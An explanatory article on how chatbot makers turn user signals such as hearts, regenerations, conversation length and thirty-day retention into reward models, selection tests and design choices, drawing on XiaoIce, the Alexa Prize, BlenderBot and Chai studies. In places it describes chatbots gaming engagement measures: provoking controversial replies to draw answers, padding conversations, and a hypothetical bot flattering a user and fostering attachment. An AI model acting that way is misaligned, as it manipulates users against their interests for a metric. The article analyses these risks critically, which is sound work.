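# How consumer chatbots learn from ratings, conversation length and return visits

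## What do chat products record, and how can it change the model?

A consumer chatbot is an app or website where a person types messages and a large language model, a program that generates text a small piece at a time, writes the replies. Some are general assistants, like OpenAI's ChatGPT or Meta AI, which people use for homework, code, recipes and often personal advice. Others are companion or character apps, like Replika, Chai and Character.AI, where the conversation itself is the product and the model plays a friend, a partner or a character from a novel.

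Companies that run chatbots keep records of how people respond to them. A *user signal* is any recorded behavior that a developer treats as evidence about a model's reply. Search engines and recommender systems have relied on such signals, especially clicks, for decades. Chat developers want them for similar reasons, since they come from real users in huge numbers and cost almost nothing to collect. A developer can train a model on these signals or use them to decide which model to release. Either use can change how the chatbot talks to everyone, including people who never rated a reply.

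### What one conversation leaves behind

A hypothetical user, Ana, asks a chat app to draft a message to her landlord, who is keeping her deposit. The app shows two drafts side by side, and she picks the left one. It is too stiff, so she taps a button for a different reply, which is called regeneration (or a retry, reroll or swipe, depending on the app). She then edits her first message to mention that the lease ended in May. She likes the next draft, so she gives it a thumbs-up, copies it and sends it. Then she types that he'll probably ignore her, as people usually do, and the conversation moves away from the deposit and continues for another forty minutes. She puts a heart on the last reply. She opens the app again the next day, and within a month she is paying for it.

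An app can log each of those steps. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), for instance, lists data the company collects, including the features people use, the actions they take, when they submit feedback on a reply, the dates and times of access, and their transaction history.

*Explicit* signals are judgments that the user chooses to give. *Implicit* signals are ones the developer reads off behavior. Not everyone draws the line in the same place: Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, who trained a Meta model on heart reactions, call the hearts implicit. But a user has to press and hold a message to leave one, and does so to express an opinion of it, so hearts belong with the thumbs. Signals also differ in *granularity*, the stretch of interaction that one value covers. (The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025)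 applies the word to parts of a single output as against the whole of it; in chat apps the range runs from one message out to weeks of use.)

| Signal | Kind | Covers | Another reason it might occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Explicit | One reply | The user rates only when delighted or annoyed |
| Heart or other emoji | Explicit | One reply | A friendly way to end the chat |
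| Choice between two replies | Explicit | One pair of replies | The user picks either, to get on with the task |
| Regeneration | Implicit | One reply | Curiosity about what else might come |
| Editing an earlier message | Implicit | One reply | The user's own typo |
| Copying | Implicit | One reply | The user wants to show a friend how bad it is |
| The next message | Implicit | One reply | Anger, or a correction |
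| Session length | Implicit | One conversation | The model is slow to get to the answer |
| Return the next day | Implicit | A day or more | A new assignment is due |
| Subscription | Implicit | Weeks | A discount |

### Rare ratings and ambiguous behavior

Explicit signals are fairly easy to interpret but rare. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examines a chat tool for software developers, where users left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns, but about 67% of conversations contained a follow-up message that the researchers could analyze for sentiment. The people who leave ratings are also unrepresentative. Wang, Li and colleagues note in *DRIFT* (2025) that they tend to hold extreme opinions, positive or negative.

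Users' next messages are more plentiful than ratings, and many of them are complaints. *DRIFT* used a dataset of 88,920 ChatGPT conversations, of which about 12% contained signs of dissatisfaction and 5% signs of satisfaction. GPT-4 assigned those labels using rules it had derived from conversations with thumbs ratings, so the percentages may reflect the peculiarities of people who rate. Such messages are also hard to train on. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried using the content of users' feedback (for example, that the user wanted a clarification) as well as whether it was positive or negative. This helped on a test of short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

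Copying illustrates the trouble with silence. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write it as a product:

$$Y = Y^* \times T$$

Here $Y^*$ is 1 if the user likes the reply, $T$ is 1 if the user would copy a reply they liked, and $Y$, the only one the app observes, is 1 if the user copies the reply. A copy therefore means that both $Y^*$ and $T$ were 1. No copy could mean that the user disliked the reply, or liked it but had no reason to copy it. The second case is much more common in some conversations than in others, because people copy factual answers into documents but hardly ever copy small talk. A developer who treats every uncopied reply as a bad one will teach the model that good small talk is bad. To avoid this, the paper estimates $Y^*$ and $T$ separately. The team tested this method on data where it had simulated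 the missing copies from existing ratings, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a real app's logs.

Mouse movements and gaze can also help predict which reply a user prefers. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid and consenting crowdworkers as they questioned chatbots, and tracked their gaze by webcam. Given the text of two replies, a standard model guessed which one the worker preferred 55% of the time, barely better than chance. With the mouse and gaze data, a model reached 64%. Most of the gain came from the mouse, probably because people have to scroll to read a long reply, so the mouse data show how far they got. The researchers worry that companies could adopt such tracking without asking users.

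Signals that cover a whole conversation or several weeks have a different defect, which is that they don't show which message made the difference. If Ana returns the next day, any of the sixty messages the chatbot sent her could be the reason. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), which describes work at the company behind Chai, gets around this with a rule of thumb that counts the last few replies before the user left as failures and all earlier ones as successes. The paper also defines two measures that recur throughout the field. *Mean conversation length* is the average number of user messages per session. *Retention* is the share of new users who are active again after a set number of days, most often thirty, and measuring it requires keeping each group of users on the same chatbot for the whole period.

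### How feedback trains a model

After its first training, on vast amounts of internet text, a model can only continue text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes an example in which a Llama model at this stage is given the start of a sentence about who was president in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then goes off topic into executive orders and calendar trivia. Developers turn such a model into a chatbot in three steps.

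Developers begin with *supervised fine-tuning*. They collect many examples of a question followed by a good answer, and train the model to predict those answers word by word. After this training, the model answers like an assistant.

Next comes the *reward model*, a second model whose job is to put a number on a reply. In the classic version, people compare two replies to the same prompt, and training adjusts the reward model $r$ to make this quantity small:

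$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_c$ is the reply people chose, $y_r$ is the reply they rejected, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the chosen reply's score rises relative to the rejected reply's score.

The last step is *reinforcement learning*. The chatbot writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for changing too much from the starting model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

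In the original method, the humans were paid annotators. User signals can replace their judgments in the second step with little other change. For example, a developer can label a reply 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it did not, then train the reward model to predict the probability of a heart. A developer can also add up several rewards with different weights, as OpenAI says it does in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Any such score only approximates what the developer wants. If the model is optimized strongly enough for the score, it may find replies that score well but don't do what the score was meant to encourage, which is known as *reward hacking*.

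### Training on a signal and selecting on it

Reinforcement learning is the most thorough way for a signal to shape a chatbot, but several other methods take less work. In *best-of-N selection*, which Irvine and colleagues used, the app generates N replies to each message and shows the user only the one that the reward model scores highest. The chatbot's parameters never change, so switching off the reward model restores its original behavior.

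*Rejection sampling* uses the same scoring at an earlier stage. The developer generates several replies to each prompt and fine-tunes the model on those with the highest reward, as Meta did for *Llama 2* (2023). This stores the preference in the model's parameters. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) modeled five user signals for Meta's AI characters but used only two of the models, and only for rejection sampling.

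Developers can also use a signal without a reward model. In an *A/B test*, the developer gives different models to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what the groups do. Because the groups are random, a clear difference in behavior is very likely due to the model. A measure used to choose which model to release is a *selection signal*, and it can be much coarser than anything a developer could train on. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention are hard for a reward model to predict from a reply, but comparing retention between two groups requires only enough time and users.

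Choosing a release based on a signal is a weak form of optimization, because an A/B test yields one decision, while a reinforcement learning run may score a million replies or more. Suppose a team builds eight candidate models that differ by accident in how much they flatter, and flattery alone determines how many users come back. If flattery follows a bell curve across candidates and the test is free of noise, the model with the best return rate will be on average 1.4 standard deviations more flattering than the typical candidate. Real tests are noisy and return rates have many causes, so the actual effect would be smaller. But the selection repeats with every release, each new batch starts from the last released model, and nobody has to decide that the model should flatter. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) makes the related formal point that an outer loop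 selecting among learners can expose an incentive to change users that is hidden from a short-sighted learner inside the loop.

The least direct way for this data to change the model is through staff decisions. Staff look at a chart of session lengths, conclude that users like a chattier character, and write new instructions for annotators or change the model's system prompt. The session lengths have then changed the chatbot without being fed into a training algorithm, and outsiders would struggle to trace the effect.

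An outsider who knows what an app collects therefore still knows rather little about how its model came to behave as it does. OpenAI's privacy policy gives training as an example of what the company may do with "Content", meaning what users type and upload. It does not name training as a use of the log of clicks and visit times, although the general purpose of improving its services would be broad enough to include it. Training on a conversation also differs from training on a signal attached to it, such as a rating. In its help page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI tells users that if they rate a reply, it may train on the entire conversation, even if they have opted out of training. That would permit OpenAI to use Ana's thumbs-up as a reward, or to use her conversation as an example and ignore the thumbs-up.

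### Influence, usefulness and being liked

*Influence* means a change in a user's beliefs, preferences, mood or attachment that raises the signal, whether or not the change benefits the user. A signal can also rise for two more welcome reasons, which are easy to confuse with influence.

Suppose Ana, late in that long evening, asks whether to drop the friend who recommended the apartment. The chatbot could suggest that she first find out what the friend knew. This might be the most useful thing anyone tells her all week, but she might well close the app after reading it. It could instead make a good joke about landlords, which she likes and gives a heart, but which doesn't change her opinion of her friend. Or it could agree that the friend betrayed her and add that it, at least, will always be there to listen. She may come away angrier, more certain and a little more attached to the app, and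 this influence makes her more likely to write again. Her next message, the length of the session and her return the next day would all count in the reply's favor. A single reply can be useful, likable and influential at once. Calming a frightened person is also influence if the calm brings them back, and few would object to it.

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2024), Pang, Roller and colleagues used logs from BlenderBot, an older Meta chatbot, to train a classifier that predicted whether a user would answer a given reply. They then had the bot write 20 candidate replies and kept the one with the highest predicted chance of an answer. Controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5%, and unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Human raters liked the results no better than the ordinary bot's. When the researchers instead chose the reply most likely to get a joyful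 answer of at least five words, controversial replies fell to 8.5% and raters preferred the new replies by 9.5 points. The researchers suspect that the first version provoked people into writing back. They did not test it on live users, so this remains a guess, but the classifier that favored those replies had learned from real conversations which replies people answer.

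## Why were social chatbots judged by conversation length before large language models?

Developers of social chatbots were trying to lengthen conversations well before ChatGPT, largely because they had little else to measure. These chatbots were meant for company, so developers couldn't judge them by whether they completed a task, such as booking a flight. The traditional alternative was the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell whether the other party is a machine, but a bot could pass it without anyone wanting to talk to it again.

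### XiaoIce and turns per session

Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, in China in May 2014. In *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, Shum, He and Li (2018) define its measure of success as *conversation-turns per session* (CPS), the average number of turns between bot and user in a session. Chai's mean conversation length is similar but counts only the user's messages. Shum, He and Li expect a web search to take one turn, a personal assistant up to three, and a social chatbot ten or more. In one of their examples, a user asks XiaoIce for the time. The bot could answer immediately, but it chats around the question before giving the time, then asks whether the user is planning a trip.

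Microsoft wanted XiaoIce to meet people's needs for affection and belonging. The argument for judging it by conversation length was that people who feel understood tend to keep talking, and the more they talk, the more the bot learns about them and the better it can help. Long conversations were therefore supposed to both show an emotional connection and deepen it.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, give the averages for six versions:

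| Version | Launch | CPS | Active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 million |
| 2 | July 2014 | 7 | 5 million |
| 3 | August 2015 | 19 | 20 million |
| 4 | August 2016 | 23 | 150 million |
| 5 | August 2017 | 23 | 500 million |
| 6 | July 2018 | 23 | 660 million |

For comparison, Microsoft's user study found an average of 9 turns in conversations between people. The growth from version to version is hard to interpret because XiaoIce's features and audience changed at the same time. The third version, for instance, added images and voice and also launched in Japan.

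The evidence that emotional connection lengthens conversations is weaker than the theory suggests. On Weibo, a Chinese social network, Microsoft tested a module for recognizing and responding to users' feelings. If feeling understood makes people talk longer, the module should have increased the average number of conversation turns per session (CPS). The chatbot's active users there rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months, but CPS did not change significantly.

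### Building a bot around the measure

Zhou and colleagues treat a conversation as a series of decisions. At each turn the *dialogue manager*, the component that chooses XiaoIce's next move, uses the conversation so far to pick either general chat or one of 230 skills, such as telling a story or reporting the weather. The chosen skill then produces the reply. The user's response supplies a reward, and the ideal policy has the highest expected CPS. This is the mathematics of reinforcement learning, but Microsoft used it mostly as a design guide. Engineers wrote many of the rules by hand, trained other parts on labeled conversations, and ran A/B tests to compare versions by CPS and number of active users.

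One part of the dialogue manager controls when to change the subject. A classifier detects signs of boredom, such as the user typing "OK" or "go on", and replies in which XiaoIce adds nothing new. A second model then suggests a topic, partly based on how often users have accepted that topic before. In a month-long A/B test, this raised the average length of general chat by 0.5 turns. In a published example, a user complains of boredom and then says it's time for bed. XiaoIce says it adores a certain singer and offers to play one of his songs, and the user stays.

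The same goal shaped the training data. People labeled possible replies 0 if they were likely to end the conversation, 1 if they would probably keep it going, and 2 if they were empathetic and likely to drive it forward. For XiaoIce's comments on users' photos, Microsoft instead computed the labels from its logs, based on how often users followed up on a comment, so it was already training on an implicit signal in the 2010s.

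Zhou and colleagues knew that a bot could inflate CPS by stretching out conversations with replies like "I don't understand, what do you mean?" They averaged CPS over one to six months and millions of users, since people eventually tire of such a bot. This helps less than it seems to, because a person who gives up on XiaoIce has no more sessions and so drops out of the average instead of lowering it. The loss would appear in the number of active users, which Microsoft tracked separately. The textbook *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) notes that turns per session usually serves as a short-term signal for information systems, and sessions per user as the long-term one.

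XiaoIce's longest recorded session lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes, with 7,151 turns. Shum and colleagues say such sessions demonstrate its value in people's daily lives. Zhou and colleagues, however, warn that people might become addicted to a personality too perfect to exist in a human, and describe a 30-minute timeout that forces users to take breaks.

### Twenty minutes with Alexa

In 2016 Amazon announced the Alexa Prize, a competition for university teams to build "socialbots" for its voice assistant. According to *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020), the grand challenge was to hold a coherent and engaging conversation for 20 minutes and earn a rating of at least 4 out of 5. Ram, Prasad and colleagues, who ran the contest, wrote in *Conversational AI* (2018) that they wanted conversations that "kept users engaged as long as possible".

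Anyone with an Alexa device could say "Alexa, let's chat" and get one of the bots, without learning which. When the user stopped, Alexa asked how they felt about speaking with this socialbot again, on a scale from 1 to 5. Users thus reported explicitly how much they wanted to return, which is otherwise an implicit signal. Early in the contest, Amazon sent more users to the bots with higher ratings, and it later used ratings to help choose the finalists.

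Most conversations were far shorter than 20 minutes. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) reports a median of 128 seconds by the end of the 2018 semifinals, 53% longer than at the same point in 2017. *Athena 2.0* (2021), which describes a later entry, gives a median of about two minutes for that year's semifinals. Many people had started the chat by accident and left after a turn or two.

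Two studies of the contest produced very different estimates of the correlation between conversation length and user ratings. In *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*, Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018) compared the bots with one another and found a correlation of 0.81 between median duration and ratings. In *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation*, Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018), whose team built the finalist Alana, compared individual conversations and found a correlation of 0.11, which means length accounted for only about 1% of the variation in ratings.

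Both figures can be right. A single rating depends on the user's mood and standards, and Venkatesh and colleagues found that users agreed poorly with each other. Averaging over thousands of conversations removes most of that noise. The averages probably reflect competence, since bots that gave fewer incoherent replies had much better ratings (the correlation between incoherence and ratings was −0.88). People stay longer with a bot that makes sense, and like it more. But this doesn't mean a team could make its bot more likable by making it more long-winded, and it helps little in judging a single conversation.

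### What a long conversation can mean

Length still had advantages over ratings. Every conversation has a length, whereas users rated fewer than half of their Alexa Prize conversations. The number of turns also doesn't depend on who is judging, while two people might give the same chat a 2 and a 5. Length is also hard to inflate with a single reply. One flattering line may be enough to earn a thumbs-up, but a conversation reaches forty turns only if the user keeps answering the bot.

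Shalyminov and colleagues compared conversation length with user ratings as training data. They trained one model to recognize replies from long conversations and another to recognize replies from highly rated ones. They then tested how often each model could tell a reply that a user had praised, with a phrase like "that was interesting", from a random one. With 500,000 training examples each, the ratings model was correct 85% of the time and the length model 82%. But the team had lengths for about twice as many conversations as it had ratings for, and with the extra data the length model overtook the ratings model, reaching 87%. The test was fairly easy, because a random reply often has nothing to do with the conversation.

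But people also keep talking for bad reasons. For example, a user whom the bot misunderstands has to repeat and correct themselves, which adds turns. Venkatesh and colleagues checked a random sample of conversations for this and judged the effect negligible. The Alana team found that some of its longest conversations came from users repeating themselves over and over, so it removed the longest 5% before training. Length worked as a signal there partly because of this filtering. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020), a thesis on Alexa Prize bots, finds that the number of turns predicts ratings as well as any other simple measure, but warns that judging bots by it could encourage redundant, annoying replies.

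Arguments also lengthen conversations. In Alana's data, longer conversations contained more turns with praise (a correlation of 0.67) but also more turns with complaints (0.49), although a long conversation has more room for both. Compulsion can lengthen conversations too, and a longer session raises CPS by the same amount whether the user is enjoying the conversation or wants to stop and can't.

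### Early training on user signals

In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) looked for better signals in what users typed. They put a diverse set of dialogue models online and collected about 46,000 exchanges. They then devised 30 possible rewards, including user laughter, positive sentiment and similarity between the user's words and the bot's. They kept the rewards that were higher for upvoted replies, which ruled out conversation length.

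The team trained new bots only on the stored conversations, so that no bot could pick up bad habits live in front of users. This is called offline reinforcement learning. The training maximizes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{q}[r(\tau)]}{c} - D_{KL}\big[q(\tau)\,\|\,p(\tau)\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a sequence of words, $r$ is its reward, $q$ is the bot in training, $p$ is the original language model, and $c$ sets how much the reward matters. The second term is the usual penalty for straying too far from the original model. Without this penalty, a bot rewarded for asking questions produced only questions and made every sentence as long as it could.

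Eighty paid workers chatted with the bots and rated them on five scales. The original model had a total score of 16.0, while the two main bots trained with the penalty had 12.2 and 11.3. The bot that scored 11.3 drew the most positive reactions from users, which the researchers measured using signs such as laughter and sentiment. Training had increased the reward it earned but made it worse to talk to, which the researchers attributed to repetitiveness caused by the small dataset. A bot trained on explicit upvotes got no more of them than the others, because users had voted too rarely to provide a good training signal.

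Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021), in *Dialogue in the Wild*, used players' behavior to compare models, not to train them. In their text game, set in a fantasy world called LIGHT, a player and a bot act out characters for six turns each, and the player then chooses whether to play again. Every scene has the same length, so a bot can't raise this *continue rate* by dragging one out. The game attracted 13,188 players over three rounds of training, in which the bots learned from the lines that players wrote. The models' continue rates ranged from 68% to 75%.

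Adding the players' lines to the training data raised the continue rate by 1.3 percentage points, while using a model about seven times larger lowered it by 3.2 points. Paid testers found that the larger model got a character or location wrong in 5.3% of its replies, compared with 9.1% for the smaller model, and also contradicted itself less. But they marked 5.3% of the larger model's replies as repetitive or boring, compared with 2.1% of the smaller model's. They rated the two models almost equally overall. A developer who chose between them by continue rate alone would have released the smaller model, which made more mistakes.

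Meta's BlenderBot 3, which opened to the public in August 2022, collected thumbs ratings and written feedback from users. Pang and colleagues deliberately ignored such explicit judgments and used 3.1 million user messages instead. Besides the two classifiers described earlier, which predicted whether the user would reply at all and whether the reply would be joyful, they trained four others based on the reply's length or sentiment.

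| What the classifier predicted | Raters' preference over ordinary bot | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Ordinary bot) | – | 32.5% | 17% | 9% |
| Any answer | −1 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| 5 or more words | +5 | 56% | 19% | 9.5% |
| 20 or more words | +12 | 46% | 17% | 12.5% |
| 5 or more words, not negative | +8.5 | 60% | 13% | 6% |
| 5 or more words, positive | +6.5 | 41% | 9.5% | 6% |
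| 5 or more words, joyful | +9.5 | 49% | 8.5% | 6% |

Raters most liked the replies chosen to get 20 words or more from the user, even though more of them were unfriendly than the ordinary bot's. The increase was only seven replies in 200, so it could be chance. The any-answer classifier chose 49 controversial replies and the joyful classifier chose 17, a difference that is less likely to be chance. All the classifiers favored replies that sought information, much like the question-asking bot in the MIT-led experiment. However, choosing the most probable candidate also raised the share of such replies, to 43%.

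Pang and colleagues also tried the signal closest to CPS, the number of turns the user had left in the conversation, but could not train an effective classifier for it. How long someone keeps talking depends on much more than any one reply.

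## What do character apps learn from swipes, rerolls and star ratings?

Users of the character app Chai regenerated replies far more often than they rated them. Its developer, Chai Research, wrote in a post about its 2023 experiments that the app served over 70 million replies a day. Users regenerated about 20% of them, edited 3% and gave star ratings to 1%, which comes to about 14 million regenerations and 700,000 ratings a day.

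### Two replies to the same message

Suppose a user named Leo is role-playing a sea voyage with a pirate captain character. The captain answers his latest message with a long speech about the weather. Leo taps for another version, gets one in which the captain draws a knife, and replies to that. The app now has two replies to the same message and a record of which one Leo rejected and which one he kept. A thumbs-up applies to only one reply, so it doesn't show what the user would have thought of a different one.

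Leo's pair fits the standard formula for training a reward model, with the knife as the chosen reply and the weather as the rejected one. A developer can also skip the reward model and use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot itself to make this quantity small:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

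Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the chatbot gives reply $y$ in conversation $x$, $\pi_0$ is that probability before training, and $\beta$ controls how far training can move the chatbot from $\pi_0$. Training makes the kept reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

Kaon's *From Single-Turn RLHF to Temporal Preference Learning*, which doesn't identify the app its data come from, calls regeneration a natural A/B test. The test is biased, though. Leo might have liked the weather speech and regenerated it to see what else the captain could say. Such curiosity mostly adds noise to the pairs, because it has little to do with which reply was better. A wish for variety does more harm because it favors whatever differs most from the first version, and a chatbot trained on enough of those pairs could drift toward bizarre replies.

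Users also usually keep the last reply they saw, because they stop rerolling when they are satisfied or tired of tapping. This again mostly adds noise if the same model wrote every version, but if the app switches to a different model or setting for the retry, the replies from the retry will look better partly because they came last.

People also regenerate replies at unrepresentative moments. *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, from MiniMax, which makes the character app Talkie and its Chinese counterpart Xingye, reports that users regenerate most at turning points in the story, such as a confession of love, because they want that moment to be perfect. A developer who labels every regenerated reply as bad, without pairing it with its replacement, might therefore teach a reward model that confessions are bad. Kaon recommends scoring the pairs with a reward model and discarding doubtful ones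 before training a chatbot on them.

### How Chai turned behavior into rewards

Conversation length influenced Chai before the company trained any models on it. Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, recalls in Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU* that his early news and recipe bots attracted nobody. Then his sister built a therapist bot, and the next day the app had 20 active users who spent an average of 20 minutes on it. He concluded that people wanted conversation more than information.

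Irvine and colleagues later tested how well such behavior could train a reward model. Their chatbot was GPT-J 6B, an open model with six billion parameters, in a version fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. Besides retention, they defined three measures:

$$\text{MCL} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{C \in D} |C| \qquad \text{RetryRate} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} G(r) \qquad \text{StarRating}_S = \frac{1}{|R^*|}\sum_{r \in R^*} H_S(r)$$

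Mean conversation length (MCL) is the average number of user messages, $|C|$, per conversation $C$ in a set of conversations $D$. The retry rate is the share of all replies $R$ that users regenerated, where $G(r)$ is 1 for a regenerated reply and 0 otherwise. The star rating is the share of rated replies $R^*$ that received at least $S$ stars out of four, where $H_S(r)$ is 1 for a reply that did and 0 otherwise.

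Mean conversation length was hard to measure reliably because a few very long conversations can shift the average, even in a large sample. Of the 531,044 conversations on Chai on October 25, 2022, half had ten or fewer messages, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. The researchers therefore counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. This made the average more stable but excluded the heaviest use. If a chatbot keeps a user talking for 110 messages instead of 90, the conversation is no longer counted, and the average usually falls.

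To train a reward model, the researchers needed a label of 1 (engaging) or 0 (not engaging) for each reply. They tried three rules. The length rule is the rule of thumb mentioned earlier, with $N$ as the number of replies in the conversation and $K$ as the number at the end that count as failures:

$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \le N-K \\ 0 & \text{if } i > N-K \end{cases}$$

With $K = 1$, a reply succeeds if the user answers it. With $K = 2$, the user must send at least two more messages. The retry rule scores a reply as 1 unless the user regenerated it. The star rule scores a rated reply as 1 if it got at least a chosen number of stars.

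Leo's voyage, cut down to five replies, comes out like this:

| The captain's reply | What Leo does next | Length rule ($K=2$) | Retry rule | Star rule (3 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Welcomes him aboard | Answers | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2. Talks about the weather | Regenerates, then answers the new version | 1 | 0 | – |
| 3. Unrolls a treasure map | Gives it 3 stars and answers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Asks where to dig | Answers | 0 | 1 | – |
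| 5. Opens the chest | Closes the app | 0 | 1 | – |

The length rule counts the weather speech as a success because the conversation continued, though from another version. It counts the question about where to dig as a failure, even though Leo answered it, along with the opening of the chest, which may have been a good ending. (With $K = 1$, the question would count as a success.) Kaon tries to avoid this problem by detecting farewells and finished stories and leaving them out of the failures. The retry rule counts the weather speech as a failure but treats all the other replies as equally good. The star rule can use only one reply, which would be a failure if the threshold were four stars. Irvine and colleagues also combined the first two rules, so that a reply had to pass both. Here, only the welcome and the map would pass.

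The researchers released their dataset publicly, so anyone can train a similar reward model. Each of its 50 million rows contains a conversation up to one of the chatbot's replies, the number of messages the user sent afterwards, whether the user regenerated the reply, and any star rating. The researchers' own reward models were small, mostly a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters that read the last 256 tokens (word pieces) of the conversation.

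The app then applied best-of-N selection to GPT-J's replies, usually with $N = 4$. In symbols, with $S$ as the set of candidates and $R$ as the reward model:

$$r_i = \arg\max_{r \in S} R(r)$$

Increasing the number of candidate replies from four to eight raised mean conversation length by 6.9%, and using sixteen raised it by 13.6%, but each doubling also doubled the cost of running the chatbot. When the researchers delayed replies by one second without changing their content, conversations became 3% shorter.

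Increasing Chai's training data on user behavior tenfold added 11.4 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the reward model ten times larger added only 5. The reward model also worked about as well on a second chatbot, a version of GPT-J fine-tuned by another group. The paper is rough in places. For example, it gives the benefit of changing $K$ from 1 to 2 as "X%", an unfilled placeholder.

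### Longer conversations and returning users

The length rule and the retry rule were first compared in A/B tests that usually lasted twelve hours. With 12 million training rows each, the length rule made conversations 50.9% longer and the retry rule made them 20.6% longer. Irvine and colleagues then ran a thirty-day test. They gave separate groups of new users a chatbot with one of three reward models or none, and recorded how many were still active on various days.

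| What the reward model predicted | Mean conversation length | Retry rate | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| The user doesn't regenerate | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

These are relative changes from the chatbot without a reward model. If 10% of its users were still active on day 30, a 30.3% gain would raise that to about 13%.

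All three reward models increased both conversation length and retention, so length was a reasonable guide to whether a reward model helped, but a poor guide to which one helped most. The model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention, while the one trained only on regenerations barely lengthened them but had about twice the effect on retention. The two differ in retention by 12.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain. The combined model's lead over the regeneration model is within the margin of error.

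The model with 30.3% better retention lengthened conversations by only 16.8%. In the abstract, lengthening conversations by up to 70% "translates to" more than 30% better retention, but the 70% comes from a different experiment. Chai's normal procedure also relied on the assumption that longer conversations mean better retention, because a reward model got a thirty-day test only if it beat the previous best on length. If the company had applied this rule strictly, it might never have learned how well the regeneration model retained users.

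It isn't clear why the regeneration model did so well. All three reward models lowered the retry rate by about the same amount, so the number of replies users rejected can't explain the difference. Perhaps the regeneration model prevented the worst replies, the ones that make a user delete the app, while the continuation model favored questions and provocations that get an answer but don't make users want to come back. The classifier trained on BlenderBot's logs to predict whether a user would answer at all did favor such replies. Irvine and colleagues don't report what kinds of replies their reward models chose, so this is a guess.

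Part of the gap could also arise because people who quit drop out of the average, as they did with XiaoIce. If the regeneration model kept casual users who would otherwise have quit, and those users chat only briefly, their short conversations would have lowered its average. A developer comparing models by conversation length alone would mistake that better retention for a failure.

### Why star ratings helped so little

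Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies. Of the ratings they gave, 84.3% were four stars, 10.8% three, 3.1% two and 1.6% one. Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model for each star-rating threshold and measured the effect on conversation length.

| Rating the reward model predicted | Change in mean conversation length |
|---|---|
| 2 stars or more | +8.7% (±2.5) |
| 3 stars or more | +9.8% (±2.6) |
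| 4 stars | +1.2% (±2.5) |

Using a reward model that predicts four-star ratings had no clear effect. Almost all replies get four stars and most of the rest get three, and the difference may depend more on the user than on the reply. A reward model that predicts three stars or more has to identify the worst 5% of replies, which is probably easier to learn. The researchers similarly concluded that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding the best ones.

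But they judged the star ratings only by conversation length. The regeneration model would also have looked weak by that measure, and nobody outside Chai knows how a star-based reward model would have affected retention.

MiniMax later came to a similar view of role-play. If a hundred users ask a sulky character "Do you like me?", they might want a hundred different answers, but nearly all would agree that a cheerful yes is wrong for that character. The company therefore designed its automated test of role-play models mainly to detect errors, such as repetition, contradictions and lines that are out of character. A less neutral part of the test penalizes replies that give the user no "hook" to respond to, which encourages the chatbot to keep the conversation going even without any data from users.

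### What later apps have confirmed

Chai and MiniMax have said more about which signals they train on than Character.AI or Replika.

| App | Signals in the app | What the company has said about training |
|---|---|---|
| Chai | Regenerations, edits, stars, continued chat | Used regenerations, continuation and stars in 2023; current mix not public |
| Character.AI | Swipes, edits, stars | "User feedback", without naming the signals |
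| Talkie | Regenerations, likes and dislikes, session length | Uses these signals from paid annotators working inside the app |
| Replika | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | No detailed account for its current models |

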